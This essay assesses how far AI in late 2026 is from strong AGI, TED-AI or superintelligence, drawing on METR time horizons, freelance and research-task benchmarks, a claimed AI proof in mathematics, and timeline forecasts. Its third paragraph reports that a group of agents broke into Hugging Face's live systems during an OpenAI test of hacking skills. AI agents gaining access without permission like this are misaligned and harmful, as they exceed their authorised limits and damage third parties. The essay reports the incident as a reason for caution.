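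Outsiders have trouble checking how much authority an AI company has transferred to its AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Customers, courts and voters can't restrain a transfer of authority that they don't know about. Narayanan's everyday organisations, such as hospitals and banks, have little say in any case, because a company can use AI in its own research before they adopt it.

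There is also some evidence that competition affects how much companies delegate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on the pace of progress, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. A company that wants this option for everyone presumably sees a disadvantage in slowing down alone, as Kokotajlo's argument implies.

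A Korean forum post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The post also gives one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, which is that a group of agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. In this small case, the agents used their ability to gain power without permission, and neither liability nor caution about delegating work would necessarily prevent that.

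Ordinary users have been less cautious than Narayanan expected organisations to be. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes an analysis of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. But some of these conversations came from Claude Code, which people use to delegate programming. A task can also matter a great deal to one person without giving the AI much power over anyone else. Anthropic had found in January that just over half of the chats on its website were collaborative, while businesses and developers who connected Claude to their own software mostly used it to automate tasks.

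## How current AI measures up to the definitions

By early December 2026, no AI system that outsiders could examine met the definition of strong AGI, TED-AI or ASI. AI had beaten every human at some tasks, including a few of the hardest problems in mathematics. But each definition covers virtually all cognitive work, and the best systems still failed at much of what people do at a computer.

It is easier to show that an AI fails these definitions than that it meets them. Finding many ordinary jobs that an AI can't do is enough to show that it isn't a TED-AI, but showing that it is one would require comparing it with top experts at nearly everything. An ASI would be even harder to confirm, because nobody can observe the threshold. But a system that trails the best people at many tasks can't be far ahead of them at virtually all tasks, so a system that isn't a TED-AI isn't an ASI either.

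### The length of task that AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress towards these milestones is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. METR first records how long human experts take over a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. The usual curve is

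*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* says how steeply success falls. If *h* is 27 hours and *β* is 1 (an invented value), the model has even odds on a 27-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a task of 6 hours 45 minutes, and a 90 percent chance on a 3-hour task.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 6.5 months over the whole record.

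The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler redid the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put METR's 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62. The old set of tasks had also become too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this much too conservative. METR's 27 hours is close to her January guess, although it comes from different tasks.

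Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor also does not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

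No particular horizon would make a system a TED-AI. The AI Futures Project used the trend in horizons to predict when AI could take over all of a company's coding. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the company's engineers. METR also compares models with skilled people, while a TED-AI must perform at the level of top experts. The models usually match or beat METR's human testers at coding and optimisation, so they may be close to that level in this area.

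### Freelance projects and research tasks

The Remote Labor Index is closer to the forecasters' test, which is whether an AI could automate 95 percent of remote jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. They counted how often judges found the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

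A score of 41.3 percent is well short of automating freelance work, but human level on this index is below 100 percent. If a second freelancer of equal skill did all the same projects, the judges would prefer the first one's work on some of them. An AI that matched an ordinary freelancer could still fall short of a top expert. Even a very high score would not show whether the AI could keep a job for a year, because a job involves more than separate projects with written instructions.

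Extrapolating from the two scores gives different results depending on the scale, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which scale is the better guide. The score rose by 38.8 percentage points in about a year, and the same rise again would take it to 80 percent. Measured as odds, it rose from 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase, and another 27-fold increase would take it to 95 percent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working inside the company completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users.

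These success rates depend partly on which tasks the researchers give the agents. If the researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the rate understates the progress. If the researchers have learned not to delegate certain tasks, the rate overstates what agents could do across the whole job. The second possibility matters more for TED-AI, because its definition includes the work that nobody delegates.

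OpenAI had announced in September, in a post also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Strong AGI would need far more autonomy than OpenAI requires of its intern.

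Strong AGI also has to be cheaper than people, and AI is becoming a noticeable expense. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day. That may be good value if the agents do the work of several people, but OpenAI's researchers still direct them.

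Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. In a small test reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its own capabilities index.

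### The invariant subspace problem

The mathematical results support the opposite conclusion. A linear operator is a rule that turns each vector into another while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, every linear operator has at least one line whose vectors all stay on that line. An operator on a space with infinitely many dimensions may have no such line. For example, there is none for the operator that adds a zero to the front of an infinite sequence and shifts the existing entries along by one. This operator does keep a larger subspace in place, since it turns any sequence that starts with zero into another that starts with zero.

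The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (the usual extension of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions) maps some closed subspace, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

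Mathematicians had worked on this question for decades, so comparing AI with the best humans here requires no judges. Together with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof three months earlier, the result makes it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. However, a list of solved problems leaves out the failures. To tell whether AI is at least as good as top mathematicians at mathematics in general, someone would have to choose the problems beforehand and count how many it solved. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and a proof doesn't show how well AI can do that.

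### Which tasks AI passes

The definitions ask about the level of top experts, so each result needs a comparison with them.

| Task | Result in late 2026 | As good as top experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving open problems in mathematics | Proofs that people had failed to find for decades | Yes, on the problems it solved |
| Coding and optimisation with checkable answers | Usually as good as METR's skilled testers, or better | Perhaps |
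| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent without help | Unclear without a human success rate |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46 percent without help | Almost certainly not |
| Freelance projects | 41.3 percent as good as the professional's | No |
| Writing code that serves models | 25 percent without help | No |
| Designing evaluations of AI | None useful | No |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Worse than people | No |
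| Learning a new job over several months | None of these tests covers it | Unknown |
| Doing errands as reliably as a good assistant | None of these tests covers it | Unknown |

AI in late 2026 is therefore uneven in its abilities, like the hypothetical system B, which excelled at research and planning but not at law. It does not meet Kokotajlo's definition of superintelligence or the other three. The table overstates how close AI is to meeting them, because it combines results from several models, some of them unreleased, while each definition requires a single system that can do everything.

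Current AI fails at more than the few percent of jobs that "virtually all" allows. Some of these failures are in designing evaluations and writing code that serves models. Both are part of the work of an AI company, where the forecasters expect AI to matter first.

The largest gaps in the evidence concern learning and reliability, both of which strong AGI requires. A test lasting a few hours can hardly show whether a system learns from experience as a new employee would. Even if a future system passed every row from mathematics to philosophy, people could still reasonably disagree about whether it was strong AGI.

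### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that passing these tests means much. In their joint article with the forecasters, they object that most benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. An AI might fix the bugs in SWE-Bench, a well-known set of programming problems, better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The forecasters agree that there is an important gap between scores and usefulness, but disagree about its size. They think some benchmarks, including HCAST, are good evidence of how close companies are to automating AI research. METR uses part of HCAST for its time horizons.

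Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap by comparing extrapolations of METR's time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work, both at 80 percent success. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam matches the models more closely, the gap falls to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

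Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's longest measured horizon is about 27 hours at 50 percent success, so the same model's horizon at 80 percent must be shorter. The gap also looks smaller at 50 percent success. OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests an internal horizon of very roughly three hours, or a ninth of METR's longest. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80 percent. Still, no plausible correction removes the gap. There is good reason to expect a gap, because people who build benchmarks need tasks that a computer can score, so they leave out the messier work.

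Predicted dates depend more on whether the gap is growing than on how large it is. If horizons double every 3.6 months and real work stays a constant factor behind, a ninefold gap adds about 11 months, and even a 133-fold gap adds about two years. In that case the forecasters could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's objection and move their dates back slightly. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did.

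By contrast, OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, from 23 to 46 percent. On the curve above, with *β* again set at 1, the horizon therefore doubled about every four and a half months, not much more slowly than METR's. Both findings could be right if agents are quickly getting better at hard tasks while still failing some easy ones. Such agents would be useful for finding a new theorem, since a single success is enough, but it would be risky to leave one in charge of a payroll.

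Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call open-world evaluations, in which somebody gives an agent a long, realistic task and examines closely what it does. They discussed one example with Stephan Rabanser and others in May 2026, after Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing code, which is easy to find because students often write small operating systems. Google also hadn't released the agents' code for others to inspect.

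A long, realistic task resembles real work more than a benchmark does, but a single run can't show how often a model succeeds, and the person who wrote the prompt may have done much of the thinking. METR's newer tests are a compromise between the two, with more open-ended tasks that people score. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor called them a welcome change and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

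### The joint predictions a year later

In November 2025, a joint article by the two camps listed what they all expected over the next few years. Two of those expectations have already failed, one by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account. The article said AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods until strong AGI arrived. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that Google's experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks with little or no help.

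The other prediction was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The invariant subspace result contradicted it more than two years before that date, at least if mathematics counts as science. People directed the Navier–Stokes work and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the later proof, so the prediction could still stand if "independently" is read strictly. But a doctoral student who solves a problem suggested by a supervisor has still made a discovery. The prediction may hold for longer in biology or chemistry, where somebody has to run the experiments.

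The prediction about benchmarks is on course. Kapoor and colleagues thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Those benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and the puzzles of ARC-AGI. The newest models could already do all but a few of METR's January tasks. Progress on the other benchmarks may differ, but neither camp would be surprised if the prediction came true early. That wouldn't settle much between them, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

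The prediction about errands remains open. None of the participants would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected AI to score high on artificial versions of such tasks but occasionally fail spectacularly on the real ones. The results from OpenAI and Epoch AI match that expectation, although neither organization tested flight bookings.

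Finally, everyone agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the forecasters only barely agreed. Their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Nothing has disproved this prediction, but the forecasters no longer believe it.

### The forecast for 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65 percent chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They describe this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, gave only even odds that this would happen before 2029.

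Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8), which is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

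This is a lot to base on one estimate. METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the estimate. Under the forecasters' model, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had a probability of less than 4 percent. They take this as a sign that the model underestimated the pace of progress. They may be right, but a surprising estimate is also more likely to be wrong than an expected one. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said that the modelling might contain errors.

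The forecasters' record so far doesn't settle the matter. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that the quantities in their scenario had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. Progress was behind the scenario on most of what they could measure in the summer, but ahead of it in November on the quantity they consider most important.

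The forecast shows that the concept is clear enough for a prediction about it to be proved wrong. If the best AI can still do only half of ordinary freelance projects at the end of 2027, TED-AI will not have arrived, and people will be able to tell without a scale of intelligence. A claim that it had arrived would be harder to judge. The post describes TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, while the group's model requires it to automate 95 percent of remote jobs. AI could meet these conditions years apart, so the forecasters would have to say which one their forecast refers to.

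Narayanan and Kapoor haven't adopted the word "superintelligence". In June 2026 their newsletter still said it was about AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". In the joint article they accept that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If TED-AI arrived in 2027, that wouldn't strictly refute this forecast, because the definition excludes physical work and allows for failure at one remote job in twenty. But it would be much harder to reconcile with their wider view. They have admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.
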